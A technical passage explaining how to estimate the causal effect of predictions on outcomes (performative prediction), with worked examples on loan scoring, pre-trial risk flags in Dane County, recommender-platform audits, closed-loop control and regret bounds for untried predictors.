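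A lender usually adds a squared term to its predictor because the term improves the fit to past repayments, which is some evidence that the direct effect is curved too. The assumption that only the predictor is curved, and not the direct effect, is easier to believe when the predictor's complexity is arbitrary. For example, a model built from decision trees might jump at an income of $41,250, where nothing in a borrower's life changes abruptly.

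High accuracy is also a problem for the method. If a predictor matched the average outcome perfectly for every x while in use, then f(x) = g₁(x) + αf(x), so f(x) = g₁(x)/(1 − α) whenever α is not 1. The predictor f would then be a multiple of g₁, which violates the last condition of the proposition. With the original linear direct effect, the perfectly accurate predictor would be ŷ = 0.6x, a straight line. So a predictor's complexity can be used to identify its effect only if the predictor makes systematic mistakes. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues mention "natural inaccuracies" as a source of identification, but a lender that keeps improving its model will tend to remove them.

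### The Census simulations

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested their conditions in 2022 on about 200,000 records of Californians from a 2018 Census Bureau survey. The features, such as age, occupation and education, were real. The researchers fitted a model to predict income and then generated the outcomes themselves from the formula

Y = βᵀX + αŷ + noise.

Here βᵀX is a weighted sum of the features, with weights from a linear regression on the real data, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The simulations varied α, the strength of the performative effect. The test data used new outcomes, generated under a new predictor fitted to shuffled labels.

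They then fitted two linear models to the data from the old predictor, one with the prediction as an input and one without, and measured both models' errors under the new predictor. For comparison, they trained a model directly on data from the new predictor. They repeated this in four conditions, which differed only in how the old predictor worked.

| Old predictor | Result of including its predictions |
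|---|---|
| Linear and deterministic | Larger errors than ignoring them |
| Linear, plus random noise | As accurate as training on the new predictor's data |
| Linear model with second-degree terms added | As accurate as training on the new predictor's data |
| Linear, rounded to four values | As accurate as training on the new predictor's data |

The linear, deterministic condition matters most to anyone who wants to use the method, because many institutions' records may be closer to it than the institutions realise. The old prediction was almost the same as βᵀX, so the regression could not separate their effects. It attributed the whole effect to the prediction and returned (1 + α)ŷ, while the model without the prediction returned (1 + α)βᵀX.

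Suppose α is 0.5 and a person's prediction falls by 2 units under the new predictor, so her outcome falls by 1. The model that ignores predictions forecasts no change and is off by 1, while the model that includes them forecasts a fall of 3 and is off by 2. Including the prediction gives a larger error whenever α is below 1, and the gap is largest when predictions have no effect. The model that ignores them is then exactly right and the other is still off by 2, so an analyst who included the prediction as a precaution would wrongly infer a large performative effect.

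Another simulation varied the predictor's complexity gradually. The direct effect was a small neural network with three hidden units, the analyst's models were equally complex in x, and α was 0.5. Errors under the new predictor fell as the old predictor's network became wider, and including the prediction helped substantially once that network had more than three units. This doesn't test the proposition exactly, since the sum of two three-unit networks can need six units and so may fall outside the model class. But it suggests that the idea can work beyond the cases in the theorem.

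Small amounts of noise worked in the randomised condition largely because the sample was large and the effect was linear. With 200,000 records and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error of the estimated effect is about 1/(0.05 × √200,000), or 0.045, which is small beside an effect of 0.5. With 5,000 records it would be about 0.28. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found in finite-sample tests that moderate amounts of data were enough for both noise and overparameterisation to work when α was 0.5.

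Finally, they tried models of the wrong form on the income data, on commuting times and on a credit dataset that records whether borrowers fell seriously behind on a loan. Predictions were binary. With probability p, a person's outcome equalled the prediction, and otherwise it was the recorded outcome. At p = 0.5, including the prediction kept accuracy close to the best available until the old and new predictors were nearly unrelated. When p was close to zero, including the prediction made forecasts slightly worse, because an accurate prediction is correlated with the outcome whether or not it influences it. This disadvantage disappeared when the researchers made the old predictor less accurate.

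These simulations are good evidence about the estimator. The failure in the linear condition is enough to show that adding the prediction to a regression is not always safe. The successes show that the method can recover an effect from realistic features and finite samples when its conditions hold. But the researchers chose how predictions affect outcomes, and in the main experiments they made the effect additive, with the same α for everybody. No person in the data responded to a prediction, so the simulations can't show that real borrowers respond additively, or that the direct effect of financial strain is simpler than a bank's credit model. A more convincing test would estimate an effect from a deterministic predictor's records and compare it with an estimate from randomised predictions in the same population.

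### Bounds instead of a single estimate

An analyst who doubts the exact form of M can assume less and settle for a range of possible effects. This is called partial identification. According to *DOLCE*, economists and statisticians derived sharp bounds on treatment effects in the 1990s, and researchers derived similar bounds for off-policy evaluation without overlap in 2024 and 2025. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses such ranges to look for improvements to deterministic rules.

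Take the lender that labels applicants high-risk at a score of 50. What would happen to an applicant with a score of 80 if she got the low label? With no assumptions, her chance of default could be anything from 0 to 100%. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow this with a smoothness assumption called a Lipschitz condition. With the label held fixed, the average outcome can change by at most λ (lambda) for each point of score. Applicants just below the cut-off default at 11%, so for a score s above 50,

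11% − λ(s − 50) ≤ default rate with the low label ≤ 11% + λ(s − 50).

The supplemental appendix to *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* gives the general formula, which takes the tightest of the limits implied by all the scores that received the label. The range widens with distance from those scores. The table applies the formula to applicants with scores of 60 and 80, who default at rates of 18% and 30% with the high label.

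| Score | Low-label default rate if λ = 0.6 points | Effect of the high label if λ = 0.6 | Effect of the high label if λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% to 17% | +1 to +13 points | −1 to +15 points |
| 80 | 0% to 29% | +1 to +30 points | −5 to +30 points |

With λ at 0.6, the lender can conclude that the high label increases defaults at both scores, though it has little idea by how much. With λ at 0.8, it can't be sure of the direction of the effect. The lender can't tell from its records which value is right, because λ limits how low-label default rates change among people who never had the low label. The bounds still rest on an untestable assumption, but the lender can see how much its conclusion depends on it.

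### Choosing for the worst case

A lender that knows only a range still has to decide where to put its cut-off. Ben-Michael and colleagues choose the rule whose improvement over the current one is greatest in the worst case:

choose π to maximise the minimum over m in 𝓜 of [V(π, m) − V(π̃)].

Here π̃ is the current rule, π is a candidate, 𝓜 is the set of outcome models that fit both the records and the assumptions, and V is the average benefit. The current rule is also a candidate, and its improvement over itself is zero, so the chosen rule can't be worse than the current one if the assumptions are true.

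Suppose the lender cares only about defaults, and λ is 0.8. Near the cut-off, the recorded default rate with the high label is 16% + 0.2(s − 50), and the worst possible rate with the low label is 11% + 0.8(s − 50). The two are equal at a score of about 58, so the lender would raise the cut-off from 50 to 58. Abolishing the high label might prevent many more defaults, but a lender following the worst-case rule would not do so because it might also cause some.

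With a finite sample, the researchers widen 𝓜 by using confidence intervals for the recorded averages. A higher confidence level makes it less likely that chance alone will lead to a harmful change, but it also makes the method more likely to keep the current rule. The guarantee also depends on how benefit is defined, so a rule that is safe by the lender's accounting could still harm its customers.

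### Pre-trial risk scores in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to the Public Safety Assessment, which helps judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, decide whether to release arrested people before trial without cash bail. One part of the assessment scores each person from 0 to 6 on factors such as previous violent convictions, and flags anyone who scores 4 or more as at elevated risk of committing a new violent crime.

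The data came from a randomised trial that covered 1,891 first arrests before a single judge, who saw the assessment in 948 of them. The trial randomised whether the judge saw the assessment but not what the assessment contained, so everybody with 5 points still had a flag. It therefore identifies the effect of showing the judge the assessment at each number of points, but not the effect of removing the flag from people with 5 points.

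With a control group, the researchers could make the weaker assumption that the effect of showing the assessment varies smoothly with the score, instead of assuming this about the rate of violent crime. To choose λ, they took the largest difference between their estimates at neighbouring scores and multiplied it by a safety factor of 1 to 10. This difference was 1.6 percentage points among people without a flag and 43.3 among people with one. With a safety factor of 3, the limit for flagged people becomes 130 percentage points per point of score, which is practically no limit. The researchers could therefore learn something about the effect of flagging fewer people, but almost nothing about the effect of flagging more.

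The choice of threshold also depends on how bad a violent crime is compared with a flag. If a crime is at most 7 times as bad as a flag, the method raises the threshold from 4 to at least 6, even with a safety factor of 10. A threshold of 6 would remove 95% of the flags. If a crime is at least 13 times as bad and the safety factor is 3, the method keeps the current threshold. The evidence for raising the threshold comes mainly from people with 5 points. Showing the judge the assessment increased cash bail decisions by more than 30 percentage points for people above 4 points, but violent crime did not fall correspondingly among those with 5 points.

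This result is more useful than a single estimate that rests on an unstated assumption, because a county can see which values and which λ would justify the change. The evidence is not especially strong, though. The researchers used 80% confidence intervals and chose λ by a rule of thumb. They also counted the cost of a flag instead of the cost of detention. When they counted the judge's bail decisions directly, the results became too uncertain to support any change.

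Ben-Michael and colleagues also tried changing the weights on the risk factors, assuming that each factor adds separately to the effect. The effect can then be identified, because people with any given value of one factor can fall on either side of the violence flag's threshold, depending on their other factors. The method again produced a more lenient flag unless a violent crime was counted as at least 14 times as bad. However, the researchers found some evidence that the factors interact, and when they allowed for interactions between pairs of factors, the method kept the existing rule.

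The researchers could learn little about the other parts of the assessment. The scores for missing court and for any new crime have six levels each, so most combinations of factors and levels never occur. For the main bail recommendation, one important group contained only three cases. They stress that a lack of strong evidence for changing a rule does not mean the rule is good.

### Later extensions

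The worst-case criterion guards against every model in 𝓜, including some that nobody would find likely. In *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization* (2023; journal version 2026), Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai instead give each model a probability and limit the expected risk that a new rule will make things worse. They apply this to the US military's system for assessing security during the Vietnam War. But the answer then depends on the probabilities chosen at the start, and where there is no overlap, more data may do little to correct them.

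*Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Zhang, Ben-Michael and Imai, 2024) gives a method for choosing new cut-offs for rules like the lender's, based on their worst-case result compared with the existing ones. The method also covers institutions with several cut-offs. If one branch of a bank sets its cut-off at 50 and another at 60, applicants who score 55 get different labels in the two branches, so the analyst can compare their outcomes.

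In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove limits on how misleading a model's accuracy in a sample can be in the worst case. In that case, an app's existing users behave as it predicts while the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks accurate in the sample but fails elsewhere. They illustrate the limits with data on assignments to job training. The limits concern the model's loss, so an employment office can't use them to determine how much its predictions changed anyone's prospects.

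*Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) tries to recover the missing variation by combining records from several domains, such as different countries or hospitals, even when the rule in use is deterministic. Suppose one branch of the lender uses ŷ = 0.8x and another uses ŷ = 0.4x. If borrowers at the two branches are alike, outcomes are 0.7x and 0.5x, and dividing the 0.2x difference in outcomes by the 0.4x difference in predictions gives the correct effect of 0.5. But if strain has a direct effect of 0.4 at the second branch instead of 0.3, outcomes there are 0.6x, and the same calculation gives 0.25. The lender would again need information about the direct effect that it can't get from either branch's records.

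## Repeated interaction between a platform and its users

After making a prediction about a loan, a lender waits years for a single outcome, whereas a video platform chooses recommendations for the same person every week and sees what she watched. In *Causal Inference out of Control*, Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) use this repetition to estimate how much recommendations change viewing. Their method can work even if the platform computes its recommendations deterministically from past data. They have in mind an outside auditor who has records of recommendations and viewing but can't run experiments.

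Their model has two equations:

x_t = f(x_{t−1}) + g(u_{t−1}) + ξ_t

u_t = h(x_t) + r(u_{t−1}).

Here x_t is what a user watches in week t, such as hours in each category, and u_t is what the platform recommends to her that week. The function f describes how much of her interest lasts from one week to the next, and g is the effect of the recommendations. The term ξ_t (xi) is a shock from outside, such as a news event. The function h is the platform's reaction to her viewing, and r carries over part of last week's recommendations, which keeps the platform from overreacting to one unusual week. The auditor wants the performative effect,

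E[x_t | do(u_{t−1} = u)] − E[x_t | do(u_{t−1} = u′)],

which in this model equals g(u) − g(u′).

### How much history to hold fixed

People who get many cooking recommendations watch a lot of cooking videos, but they did so before the recommendations too. Comparing users with the same history doesn't solve this problem, because it destroys overlap. The platform computes u_{t−1} from x_{t−1} and u_{t−2}, so two users with the same values of both always get the same u_{t−1}. A little randomness in the recommendations wouldn't help much, because the number of possible histories multiplies every week and few users would share the same one. With three levels of viewing, there are 3 one-week histories, 9 two-week histories and 27 three-week histories.

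The auditor doesn't need the whole history, though. In the model, this week's viewing depends on last week's viewing, last week's recommendations and a new shock. Anything earlier matters only through last week, so it is enough to hold x_{t−1} fixed:

E[x_t | do(u_{t−1} = u)] equals the average of E[x_t | u_{t−1} = u, x_{t−1} = x] over all values x of last week's viewing.

Users who watched the same amount last week may still have received different recommendations that week, because the platform carried over different recommendations from the week before.

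### Two shocks and a responsive platform

Suppose x is a viewer's weekly hours of cooking videos above or below normal, and u is the number of cooking recommendations above or below normal, in tens. Let

x_t = 0.6x_{t−1} + 0.3u_{t−1} + ξ_t and u_t = 0.5x_t + 0.4u_{t−1}.

The four coefficients are a, b, c and d, in that order. The auditor wants to know b, which is 0.3, so ten more recommendations add 0.3 hours of viewing the next week. Ana and Ben both start from zero. Ana has shocks of 1 in week 1 and −0.2 in week 2, and Ben has a single shock of 0.55 in week 2.

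| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing in week 1 (x₁) | 1 | 0 |
| Recommendations in week 1 (u₁) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Viewing in week 2 (x₂) | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Recommendations in week 2 (u₂) | 0.475 | 0.275 |
| Viewing in week 3 (x₃) | 0.4725 | 0.4125 |

In week 2 Ana and Ben watch the same amount, but Ana gets two more recommendations because the platform carries over part of her week 1. In week 3 she watches 0.06 hours more than Ben. Dividing 0.06 by 0.2 gives 0.3, the true effect.

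The auditor can make this comparison even if there is no Ben in the records. A viewer with no earlier recommendations would get u₂ = 0.5x₂ and then watch x₃ = 0.75x₂, where 0.75 is a + bc. So

b = (x₃ − 0.75x₂) / (u₂ − 0.5x₂) = (0.4725 − 0.4125) / (0.475 − 0.275) = 0.06/0.2 = 0.3.

If d were 0, the platform would not use Ana's first week and would give both viewers 0.275, so the denominator would be zero. We could tell from the records that 75% of any change in viewing lasts into the next week, but not how much of that the platform causes.

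Cheng and colleagues prove a general version for functions that need not be linear. A *consumption shock* is outside noise that could push viewing to any value. A platform is *responsive* if r(h(y) + c), the influence of one week's viewing y on the next week's recommendations, is smooth, can produce any possible recommendation, and is never flat in any direction. Their example is a platform that adjusts how many adverts it shows a user based on how many she clicks on. Each new number of adverts is (1 − k) times the previous number plus k times her latest number of clicks, where k depends on how fast the model learns. This platform is responsive unless k is 0, when her clicks have no effect, or 1, when the previous number of adverts has no effect.

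If the platform is responsive and consumption shocks occur in two consecutive weeks before the outcome, the effect of any recommendation relative to any other can be identified from the records. The first shock leads to different recommendations for different users, and the second makes it possible for users with different histories to have the same current viewing.

It is less clear whether two shocks are necessary. According to the preprint, *Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), every system has some starting distribution for which the effect can't be identified with fewer than two shocks. The 2024 theorem is only that at least one system has such a distribution, although the introduction still calls the conditions necessary and sufficient. Neither version rules out learning the effect after one shock in some cases, for instance if users already had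 varied recommendations when the record began.

The first requirement can't hold literally, since weekly viewing hours can't be negative. In practice, the auditor can learn only about the recommendations that real shocks led to. Cheng and colleagues suggest studying the period after an unexpected news event, but an event that raised everyone's viewing equally would create no differences between users to compare.

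### A longer record in place of a second shock

If all four functions are linear, a longer record can make up for having only one shock. Suppose Ana's only shock is the first one. She then has x₂ = 0.75, u₂ = 0.575 and x₃ = 0.6225. An auditor whose records start in week 2 knows only that

0.75a + 0.575b = 0.6225.

The true pair (0.6, 0.3) fits, but so does (0.83, 0), which would mean that recommendations have no effect. Data from other viewers doesn't help, because their numbers are all multiples of Ana's. A record that includes week 1 adds the equation a + 0.5b = 0.75, and only the true pair satisfies both equations.

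With several categories of video, the coefficients become matrices A, B, C and D. If the auditor has K weeks of records before the outcome, with K at least 2, and a shock in the first of them that varies in every direction, then B is identified when the matrix

[DC, D²C, …, D^{K−1}C]

has full row rank. This means that earlier changes in viewing can move the recommendations in every direction. Suppose that a platform reacts directly only to cooking videos, and that its sports recommendations depend on last week's recommendations for both categories. With K = 2, the carried-over parts of the two kinds of recommendation always move in a fixed proportion, so the auditor can't separate their effects. With K = 3 the proportion varies and the auditor can. Each extra week makes the condition easier to meet.

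More shocks seem to help in a similar way. Cheng and colleagues simulated a linear system with 100 dimensions, of which the platform's direct reaction covered only 80. Records of two consecutive weeks did not identify the effect after two weeks of shocks, but did after three. They suspect that additional shocks are equivalent to a longer record but have not proved it.

### The two-stage regression

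The auditor doesn't know the 0.5 and 0.75 in the formula for b, so Cheng and colleagues estimate them from many users' records:

1. Regress u₁ on x₁ to get Ĉ, an estimate of C.
2. Regress x₂ on x₁ to get Ĥ, an estimate of A + BC.
3. Regress x₃ − Ĥx₂ on u₂ − Ĉx₂. The slope is the estimate of B.

The proof of accuracy assumes that everyone starts from zero and that there is no shock in week 3, but the method is more robust than these assumptions suggest. On a platform that has run for years, Ĉ will also include some of the carry-over from earlier recommendations, but Ĥ then settles at A + BĈ, and the errors in Ĉ and Ĥ cancel in the last step.

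The squared error is inversely proportional to the number of users, as in ordinary regression, but it can be large when there are few users. In the cooking example, where weekly shocks have a standard deviation of one hour, the standard error of b is about 6.25/√n, or about 0.06 with 10,000 users. If the platform carried over 10% of its last recommendations instead of 40%, the standard error would be 0.25 with the same number of users, and the auditor would need sixteen times as many users to reduce it to 0.06.

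When there are two shocks, an ordinary regression of x₃ on x₂ and u₂ also recovers b. This is predicting from predictions again, and the variation comes from the platform's memory. For nonlinear effects, Cheng and colleagues suggest grouping the data and computing the average over last week's viewing directly. That estimate is undefined if some group never received the recommendation being studied.

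### A simulated recommender

Cheng and colleagues tested the grouped estimate in RecLab, a simulator of recommendation systems, with 1,000 items, 2,000 users and four topics. They followed one user and estimated the average rating she would give an item on topic 1 if the platform recommended it. Her underlying rating for that topic was 4.076 out of 5. She added a point whenever she had seen the same topic in her last three recommendations, so her memory was longer than the model assumes.

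After 751 recommendations, with only the user's previous rating held fixed, the estimate was 4.61 for a platform that recommended at random, against a true value of 4.65. For EASE, an algorithm that learns from ratings, the estimate was 4.74 against a true value of 4.76. (A table in the same paper gives 4.58 and 4.68.) A gap was also visible for a version of EASE that had stopped learning. The true values ignore the five-point ceiling. If the ceiling applies to the bonus point too, they should be about 4.60 and 4.70, so the closeness of any one estimate to its stated true value doesn't mean much.

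Holding three past ratings fixed would match the user's memory, but it left gaps in the data. Under the random platform, 4 of the 27 combinations of past ratings had no recommendation on topic 1. These combinations made up 4.1% of the record, and the missing share for EASE was 6.6%. The gaps left the estimate undefined, and filling them with her average rating made the estimates too low.

The true values differ between the platforms because EASE repeated topics more often, so the user was more often in the mood to add a point. Since the number depends partly on the current algorithm, an auditor couldn't use it to forecast the user's ratings under a new recommender that repeated topics less.

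### Avocado prices

In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues applied the same idea to real avocado sales in two US regions from 2015 to 2018. Price replaces the platform's action, and the number of avocados sold replaces viewing. They split prices and sales into high and low, and varied how many past periods of sales they held fixed. The table shows the share of the data for which the estimate was undefined.

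| Past periods held fixed | Undefined at a high price | Undefined at a low price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 4.6% | 0% |
| 7 | 15.1% | 9.0% |
| 9 | 25.9% | 19.7% |

With one past period, the estimated effect of a high price was a drop in sales of about 15%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a short history avoids the overlap problem "while still accurately modeling reality". The table supports the claim about overlap. The claim about accuracy rests on a bootstrap test, which compares estimates from resampled data with an estimate from the original data, not with the true effect of price, which is unknown. The model also relates sales to the price in the previous period, whereas shoppers presumably respond mostly to the current price.

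### If users have longer memories

The method requires Ana's viewing in week 1 to affect her recommendations in week 2. Her week 1 viewing can affect what she watches in week 3 only through those recommendations and what she watches in week 2.

Small violations matter a great deal. Suppose Ana goes back to some of the videos she found in week 1, which adds 0.06x₁ to her viewing in week 3. Then x₃ is 0.5325, and the formula gives

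(0.5325 − 0.4125) / 0.2 = 0.6,

twice the true effect. If she were a little bored with cooking instead, and the extra term were −0.06x₁, the estimate would be zero. The error is the direct effect of old viewing divided by cd, here 0.2, so a platform with a weak memory magnifies any memory its users have.

Cheng and colleagues reply that few influences on viewing last long, and that the auditor can add lasting habits to x_t, such as each user's long-run share of clicks in each category. This is reasonable, but every addition makes it harder to find users who match. They also point out that platforms retrain their models daily or even hourly, so recommendations depend mainly on the recent past. That supports the model's use of a short history, although a platform that relied only on the newest data would have the d = 0 problem.

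Further simulations of systems with longer memories, using 256 records, compared the two-stage regression with a method that adjusts for the full history. When the longer-range effects were no stronger than the ordinary ones, the two-stage regression had smaller errors at about 8 or more dimensions. When they were at least ten times stronger, it had smaller errors only from about 77 dimensions. An auditor with many variables and little data may therefore get a more accurate estimate by ignoring the older history, but that estimate can still be badly wrong.

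### Additivity, change and hidden causes

The model adds the effect of recommendations to that of past viewing, so ten more recommendations have the same effect on a heavy viewer as on a light one. If the effects actually differ, the grouped estimate still gives an average effect, but that average changes with the mix of viewers. The two-stage regression can't be relied on for an average effect in this case, because it assumes that every relationship is linear.

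Users' behaviour must also stay the same throughout the recorded weeks. If an app redesign increased the share of viewing that carried over from week 2 to week 3 from 60% to 65%, the two-stage regression would estimate b at about 0.49, because it takes Ĥ from the earlier weeks. The ordinary regression on x₂ and u₂ would still give 0.3, because it uses only the last step.

A hidden common cause is probably the hardest problem for an outside auditor. If a platform promotes football just before a World Cup, football viewing will rise anyway, and the auditor will wrongly attribute that rise to the recommendations. In their general theorem, Cheng and colleagues can relax full independence of the shocks to the condition that the average shock in the final week is the same whatever the user had watched and the platform had recommended. The World Cup violates this weaker condition too. Their linear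 theorem requires the shocks in different weeks to be fully independent, so it does not apply when a craze lasts a month.

### Later work on these assumptions

One way to deal with a hidden cause is to use an instrument, which affects the outcome only by changing the action, as the high-risk label did when it was only advice to a loan officer. For a video platform, the instrument might be a random server fault that blocks some recommendations. *When are time series predictions causal?* (2026) extends the loan officer calculation to time series with feedback by comparing cases with the same history. The instrument in *Semiparametric Inference for Dynamic Causal Effects from Observational Time Series* (2026) can depend on past hidden shocks, but in its simulated design those shocks must be unrelated from one period to the next, so a month-long craze would again be a problem.

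Other work relaxes these assumptions less than it seems to. *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (2026) handles long histories by estimating the effects of small random shifts from the treatments people actually received. This makes weak overlap less of a problem, but a deterministic platform provides no alternative treatments, even similar ones. *Dynamic causal inference with time series data* (2026) assumes that outcomes don't feed back into the variables the analyst adjusts for, and recommends other methods where they do. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) lets the data depend on every model deployed so far, but it studies whether learning stabilizes and doesn't estimate the effect of decisions on outcomes.

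An auditor can drop most of these assumptions if the platform cooperates. In *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) note that many recommendation systems and chatbots already choose content partly at random. They ask the platform to log, for each user, one item it could have shown but didn't, and an estimate of how likely that item was relative to the one it showed. Each interaction then serves as a small experiment, and the auditor doesn't need a theory of how long users remember. The method doesn't work if the platform's choices are fully deterministic.

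### The same problem in control engineering

Engineers met this problem decades earlier, when they tried to learn how a factory process responds to its controls without switching off the automatic regulator. Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, derived necessary and sufficient conditions for identifiability with a linear, noise-free regulator. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, give an example that is almost the d = 0 case. If the regulator's action is always a fixed multiple of the latest output, the engineer is in the same position as the lender with ŷ = 0.8x, and knowing the multiple doesn't help. They also show that an engineer generally can't tell from the data alone whether an experiment of this kind identified the system. Likewise, an auditor has to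 learn about the platform's memory from how the platform is designed.

*Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (Hu, Zachariah and colleagues, 2025) restates that, for a class of linear systems, ordinary data are informative enough to identify the system if the regulator is complex enough, or the delay long enough, relative to the process. Otherwise, the paper's method adds a small probing signal to the control, chosen step by step to keep the output within limits set by the method's user. For a platform, this would mean slightly altering some recommendations while limiting how much anyone's viewing could change.

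Gustavsson and colleagues' own remedy is to switch between two regulators that react with different strength, which requires no probing signal. Suppose the video platform has no memory, and changes its reaction to an extra hour of viewing from five recommendations to eight. The share of viewing that lasts into the next week rises from 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75 to 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.84. Dividing the 0.09 increase by the 0.3 change in the platform's reaction gives 0.3, the effect that the engineer could not have identified from either version of the platform alone.

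## Comparing successive deployments

An engineer who switches between two regulators can attribute any change in the data to the switch, because the factory otherwise stays the same. A lender can't assume that its conditions stay the same. Suppose 12% of its borrowers default under an old scoring rule and 15% under a new one. The new rule may have caused the whole increase of three percentage points. A recession may have caused it instead, with the rule having no effect, or the recession may have added five points while the rule prevented two. The two default rates are consistent with all three explanations, and data on more borrowers would make the rates more precise without showing which explanation is right.

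A lender with many branches can separate the effect of a new rule from that of the economy by switching only some branches to it. If defaults rise from 12% to 15% at the branches that switch and from 12% to 14% at those that keep the old rule, the estimated effect is 3 − 2 = 1 percentage point. This estimate is valid if defaults in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the new rule. That is doubtful if managers introduced the rule first where defaults were already rising, so the lender should choose at random which branches switch. It can also switch every branch, each on a random date, and use those still waiting as the comparison.

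The precision of such a trial depends more on the number of branches than on the number of loans. Suppose local conditions make the change in default rates vary between branches with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If 10 of 20 branches switch, the standard error is about 0.9 points however many loans each branch makes. The lender would need about 125 branches for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point effect.

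A new rule may also change where people apply. Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, note that when one bank tightens its approval threshold, more applicants may turn to other banks. If they turn instead to a branch that still uses the old rule, the new rule changes who borrows there, and that branch no longer shows what would happen without the new rule.

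When outcomes respond slowly to a new predictor, an early comparison captures only part of its effect. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe models with memory, in which each period's data depend on both the deployed predictor and the previous period's data. Suppose a lender's new rule will eventually raise defaults by four points, with half of the remaining adjustment happening each year. A comparison would show a rise of two points after one year and three after two years. If the lender switched rules every year, its comparisons would mix the late effects of one rule with the early effects of the next. Switching back to the old rule is a useful check for drift in the economy, but here defaults would take years to return to their old level.

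### Bounding the loss of an untried predictor

Even a perfect comparison of two rules doesn't show how a third would perform. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, get some way towards an answer by assuming only that similar predictors lead to similar data. They measure the difference between two sets of data by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance one would have to move the data points to turn one set into the other. With φ for a deployed predictor and θ for an untried one, the assumption is

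W(D(φ), D(θ)) ≤ ε‖φ − θ‖.

The number ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the predictor's parameters.

The bound follows from the earlier split of performative risk, PR(θ), into a candidate's loss on existing data and the change in loss that its own influence on people would bring. The lender can estimate the first part, Risk(θ, D(φ)), from its files. The second part compares the same predictor's loss on two sets of data. If moving a data point by one unit changes the loss by at most L, this part can't exceed L times the distance between the two sets. So

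Risk(θ, D(φ)) − Lε‖θ − φ‖ ≤ PR(θ) ≤ Risk(θ, D(φ)) + Lε‖θ − φ‖.

With several past deployments, the lender calculates these limits from each and keeps the tightest.

For the coins with a feature X of +1 or −1, the predictor puts the chance of heads at ½ + θX, and the true chance is ½ + 0.2X + 0.2θX, so the sensitivity is 0.2. Under squared loss, with θ between −0.5 and 0.5, changing a result from tails to heads changes the loss by at most 1, so L is 1. Suppose the analyst has deployed only θ = 0, whose loss was 0.25.

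| Untried θ | Loss on the data from θ = 0 | Limits on its performative risk | True performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.20 to 0.24 | 0.216 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.17 to 0.25 | 0.194 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.20 |

The predictor θ = 0.1 has a loss of at most 0.24, so any predictor whose loss has a lower limit above 0.24 cannot be the best. A single deployment therefore rules out every θ below about 0.017, which is slightly more than half of the range.

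Bandit algorithms, which choose repeatedly among options and learn from the reward of each choice, would normally use much less of the data. They would record only that θ = 0 had a loss of 0.25, and would have to allow for the loss changing with θ even on fixed data. Their limits on the loss at θ = −0.5 would be 0.25 plus or minus 1.1, which rules out no possible value because the loss is always between 0 and 1.

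The algorithm's weakness is that it needs ε, an upper limit on the strength of the performative effect, from the start, when the lender is still hoping to learn that strength. An analyst who set ε at 0.1 would put the loss of θ = −0.5 between 0.65 and 0.75, when it is 0.60. Past deployments can show that ε is too small, if their data differ by more than it allows, but they can't prove that it is large enough for untried predictors. The smoothness limit λ in the Dane County study had the same weakness.

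### Why the search slows down with dimension

Jagadeesan and colleagues turn the bound into an algorithm. It deploys predictors spread over the candidates that are still in contention, discards those that can no longer be the best, and repeats the process with a finer spread. They judge it by its regret, the total extra loss over T deployments compared with always using the best predictor:

Reg(T) = Σ (E[PR(θ_t)] − min PR).

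Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, the regret is at most

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) · (Lε)^(d/(d+2)).

Here d is the zooming dimension, which describes how quickly the number of nearly optimal candidates grows as the spacing between candidates shrinks. It is at most the number of parameters, and can be smaller if the loss rises steeply away from the best predictor.

When the second term dominates, the average regret per deployment shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(d+2)). Halving it takes 2^(d+2) times as many deployments, which is 8 times as many when d is 1 and 4,096 times as many when d is 10. The number grows with d because a space with more dimensions takes more deployments to cover. Suppose each parameter can take any value in an interval of length 1, and the lender wants every candidate to be within 0.1 of a predictor it has deployed. Five deployments are enough for one parameter.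 Two parameters need at least 25, and ten need at least 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, which would take nearly 190,000 years at one deployment a week.

If predictions have no effect, ε is zero and only the √T term is left. One deployment then provides data for judging every candidate, and the remaining regret comes from sampling error. The regret from the search therefore depends on how strongly people react, not on how complicated the loss function is.

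### Assuming that the data shift in a straight line

A lender that is willing to assume more can manage with far fewer deployments. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, study location families, in which

z = z₀ + μθ.

Here z₀ is a data point as it would have been without performative effects, and the unknown μ is how far each parameter moves it per unit. Suppose borrowers report average savings of $2,000 when the scoring rule gives savings no weight, and $2,300 when the weight is 0.5. Then μ is $600 per unit of weight, and the lender can forecast $2,600 at a weight of 1 without trying it. The two points would also fit a curve that levels off at $2,350, so the lender needs a third deployment to check that the effect is linear.

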